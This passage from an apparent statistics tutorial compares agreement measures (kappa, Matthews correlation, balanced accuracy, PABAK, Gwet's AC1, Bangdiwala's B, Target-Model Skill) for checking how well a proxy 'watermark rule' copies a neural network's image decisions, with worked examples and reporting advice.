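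Neither figure is corrected for chance. An unrelated rule with the watermark rule's base rates would score 0.11 on "yes" and 0.89 on "no". Correcting the watermark rule's two figures for chance, as kappa does for raw agreement, makes both 0.49. Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more informative than Cohen's kappa*, describe a family of measures that become kappa after this correction. Kappa therefore can't show which decision the rule handles badly, so it helps to give the uncorrected figures too.

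Agreement on "yes" is the same as the F1 score that Bastani and colleagues used. It combines the percentage of the network's flagged cases that the rule also flags (60% for the watermark rule) with the percentage of the rule's flagged cases that the network also flags (50%). Both percentages are worth reporting too, because they can differ widely between rules with similar agreement on "yes". They are 35% and 100% for the central-watermark rule, and 100% and 39% for the any-text rule, but the two rules' agreement on "yes" is 0.52 and 0.56, close to the watermark rule's 0.55.

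### Balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy against the network, which Tredowicz and colleagues called balanced fidelity, is the average of the rule's agreement rates on the network's yeses and noes. For the watermark rule it is (0.600 + 0.933) / 2, or 0.77. Any constant rule, such as "always no", scores 0.50 because it matches all of the network's yeses or all of its noes, and none of the others.

Youden's J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. It is 0.53 for the watermark rule and 0 for a rule that always gives the same answer. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends either measure for choosing a judge, such as a language model that labels other models' outputs, when the aim is to compare how often those models misbehave.

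The same arithmetic applies to a proxy rule. Suppose the network flags 10% of one archive and 20% of another. If the watermark rule's two rates are the same in both, it will flag 12.0% and 17.3%. The difference between the archives shrinks from 10 percentage points to 5.3, which is 10 multiplied by J. A rule with a higher J would preserve more of the difference.

When the share of images the network flags drops from 50% to 1%, the watermark rule's kappa falls from 0.53 to 0.13, but its balanced accuracy stays at 0.77. Balanced accuracy is therefore useful for comparing results from test sets with different base rates. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, generally prefer the Matthews correlation but make exceptions for comparisons between datasets and for datasets with unrepresentative base rates.

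Balanced accuracy can be high even when most of a rule's flags are wrong. If the network flags 10 of 1,000 images and a rule flags 60, including all 10, balanced accuracy is 0.97. But 50 of the rule's 60 flags are false, and kappa is only 0.27.

### The Matthews correlation

Brian Matthews introduced this measure in 1975 to evaluate predictions of an enzyme's structure. For two classes, it is the ordinary correlation between two lists of decisions, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0:

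Matthews correlation = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

The correlation for the watermark rule is 48,000 / 97,488, or 0.49. For "always no", the numerator and denominator are both 0, so the correlation is undefined, and programs often substitute 0. Kappa is 0 for this rule without any substitution, which is convenient when a constant rule is one of the standard comparisons.

Delgado and Tibau show that, for two classes, kappa is the harmonic mean of two quantities and the Matthews correlation is the geometric mean of the same two. For the watermark rule the quantities are 0.545 and 0.444, which gives 0.490 for kappa and 0.492 for the correlation. When both quantities are positive, kappa is never higher than the correlation, and the two are equal only if b equals c, that is, when the rule flags as many images as the network does.

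The gap between the Matthews correlation and kappa grows as the base rates move apart. A rule that flags 500 images, including all 100 that the network flags, has a Matthews correlation of 0.33 and a kappa of 0.20. This gap of 0.13 is close to the maximum of 0.14 for a two-class table where both measures are positive.

Chicco, Warrens and Jurman call the difference between kappa and the Matthews correlation negligible for classifiers that do better than chance, but it can change which rule looks best. The central-watermark and any-text rules have the same kappa as the original watermark rule, but their Matthews correlation is 0.57, compared with 0.49 for the original. Their correlation is higher because it falls less than kappa does when a rule flags far too few or too many images.

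The Matthews correlation is the better choice if the explanation is only that a feature makes a flag more likely, but kappa is fairer if the explanation also implies a particular number of flags.

### The case against kappa as a performance measure

Delgado and Tibau object that a worse classifier can receive a higher kappa. In one of their families of tables, a classifier has one correct "yes", one correct "no", five false yeses and five missed yeses. Kappa and the Matthews correlation are both −0.67. If the missed yeses rise from 5 to 100 and the other counts stay the same, the correlation falls to −0.82, as it should, but kappa rises to −0.10.

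The same arithmetic applies when a network's decisions replace the true labels. But both kappas in the example are negative, so a tester would reject either rule in its current form. The second table also has 101 cases where the right answer is "yes", compared with 6 in the first, so the two classifiers were not tested on the same set of cases.

Comparisons of proxy rules normally keep the network and the images fixed. In that case, if the original rule has a kappa of at least zero, a rule that loses some of its matches and gains none has a lower kappa, for any number of classes. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreements, and each lost match adds 1 to the observed number but changes the expected number by less than 1.

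Chicco, Warrens and Jurman also find that the serious conflicts between kappa and the Matthews correlation occur among negative values. When two sets of decisions never match, the Matthews correlation is −1, but kappa can be anywhere from −1 to 0. They argue that a kappa near 0 in such cases wrongly suggests guessing.

This criticism does apply to proxy rules, because a Matthews correlation of −1 makes it obvious that the reversed rule would perfectly copy a two-class network. The correlation is worth reporting whenever kappa is below zero.

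### PABAK and Gwet's AC1

Other coefficients try to remove the paradoxes. Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed PABAK, short for prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa. It is the kappa a table would have if raw agreement stayed the same but the prevalence and bias indices were both zero. Chance agreement is then 0.50, so

PABAK = 2p_o − 1

PABAK is 0.80 for the watermark rule and 0.80 for "always no", because it is only raw agreement on a different scale. With two classes it is identical to the older coefficient S. Its relationship to ordinary kappa shows what the adjustment does:

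PABAK = κ(1 − PI² + BI²) + PI² − BI²

The term that contains kappa contributes 0.19 of the watermark rule's 0.80, and the prevalence and bias indices contribute the other 0.61. For "always no", the kappa term is zero, so the indices contribute all of the 0.80.

The argument for AC1 is more developed. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives an example in which two raters agree on 94% of 125 people, yet kappa is −0.02. Gwet considers such a low value very difficult to justify.

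In Gwet's model, a rater knows the answer in some cases and tosses a coin in the rest. Agreement by chance can occur only when at least one rater guesses, but kappa's chance term treats every decision as a possible guess. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the answers are split. If q is the average of the two base rates for "yes", the estimated probability that at least one rater guessed is 4q(1 − q). Half of those cases should match by luck, so

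AC1 = [p_o − 2q(1 − q)] / [1 − 2q(1 − q)]

For the watermark rule, q is 0.11, the chance term is 0.196 and AC1 is 0.88. For "always no", q is 0.05, the chance term is 0.095 and AC1 is 0.89.

Gwet tested AC1 on simulated raters who guessed 5% of the time, in a population where 95% of cases were positive. On average, AC1 was within 1% of the reliability that the guessing model implies, while kappa was 32% to 39% too low. If raters know most answers and occasionally guess, AC1 estimates their reliability much better than kappa does.

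Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, reply that this result is unsurprising, because Gwet took the "true" reliability from the same model that produced AC1. They add that 2q(1 − q) is the probability that two unrelated raters with base rate q would disagree. For the watermark rule, this probability is 0.196, which is 1 minus Scott's chance agreement of 0.804.

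If raw agreement stays the same, AC1 rises and kappa falls as one answer becomes rarer. In Vach and Gerke's example, two raters each say "yes" to 90% of cases and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement those base rates allow. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* recommends another alternative, Bangdiwala's B, which is (a² + d²) / [(a + b)(a + c) + (c + d)(b + d)]. The table below compares all these measures for the watermark rule, "always no" and an unrelated rule that flags 120 images.

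| | Watermark rule | Unrelated rule | Always no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Kappa | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.49 | 0 | undefined |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Agreement on "yes" | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Agreement on "no" | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| AC1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

PABAK gives the empty rule the same score as the informative one, and AC1 and B score the empty rule slightly higher. This may be acceptable for two doctors who have both examined every patient, since a long run of matching noes may show that both recognise healthy people. But the empty rule always gives "no", whatever the case. Testers calculate chance-corrected agreement partly to detect such rules, and these three coefficients can't detect them.

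Gwet's model also doesn't fit a fixed rule and a classifier that always gives the same answer for the same image. In the model, every answer that isn't a guess is correct, so two raters who never guess can't disagree. The watermark rule and the network never guess, but they disagree on 100 images.

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that AC1's chance term cannot exceed 0.5, even if some raters answer completely at random. AC1 is therefore often much higher than kappa, and verbal scales designed for kappa don't suit it.

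According to Vach and Gerke, researchers have nevertheless used Landis and Koch's labels for AC1 since *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) compared the two coefficients on diagnoses of personality disorders. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also advises against using the labels this way. On Landis and Koch's scale, the unrelated rule's AC1 of 0.76 would count as "substantial" agreement.

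### Networks that output probabilities

Many networks output a probability, which someone then converts to a decision. The conversion loses information, since 0.51 and 0.99 both become "yes". *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* compares the probabilities directly. Disagreement, D, is the squared difference between the rule's probability and the network's, averaged over the inputs. The score is

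Target-Model Skill = 1 − D(rule) / D(reference)

The reference is a simple predictor that the tester chooses and names. A perfect copy of the network scores 1, a rule that does only as well as the reference scores 0, and a rule that does worse scores below 0.

Kappa has the same form, because it is 1 minus observed disagreement divided by expected disagreement. If we treat each decision as a probability of 0 or 1, D is simply the share of mismatches. Kappa is then the skill of a rule compared with a shuffled copy of itself. Other references give the watermark rule very different scores:

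| Reference | D(reference) | Watermark rule's skill |
|---|---|---|
| The rule's own decisions, shuffled | 0.196 | 0.49 |
| Always no | 0.10 | 0 |
| A probability of 0.10 for every image | 0.09 | −0.11 |

The last score is negative because the watermark rule always outputs complete certainty, and squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the rule instead gave each image a probability equal to the share of its group that the network flags (0.50 with a watermark, 0.045 without), D would fall from 0.10 to 0.068, and skill against the same reference would rise to 0.24. A tester who reports this score should therefore state the reference and whether the rule outputs probabilities or only yes and no.

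The paper used the score to test local explanations, which describe a network's behaviour only near one input. Its author trained a small network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, then chose 50 locations where the network was almost undecided. Around each location, they fitted a simple logistic formula to the network's outputs at 3,000 random points and tested it on 4,500 new ones. The reference prediction was always the network's average probability over the fitting points.

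Average skill was 0.742 over the whole neighbourhoods but only 0.258 within 0.3 units of the location the formula was supposed to explain. The overall score mostly reflected distant points, because only 4.3% of the test points were within 0.3 units and more than three quarters were over 0.7 units away, where skill was 0.795. In the inner region, the formula's probability typically differed from the network's by about 0.33.

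All 50 locations were on the boundary between the two classes, so the contrast may be smaller elsewhere. But a kappa calculated over all images can hide poor agreement on one kind of image in the same way.

A second experiment used census data and LIME, a popular local explanation method. Shuffling features among the sampled records changed the top-ranked feature in 16% to 20% of 250 explanations, compared with 8% for drawing a new sample without shuffling. Average squared disagreement with the model stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066. Explanations that rank different features first can therefore have almost the same fidelity.

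### What to report

*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* notes that earlier researchers had already advised publishing several figures with kappa, and that this often doesn't happen. For a proxy rule, a short list is enough:

- the full table of counts, from which readers can calculate every two-class measure described here except Target-Model Skill, which needs the probabilities
- raw agreement
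- kappa with its confidence interval
- agreement on each class
- the same scores for a constant rule and a rival rule on the same images
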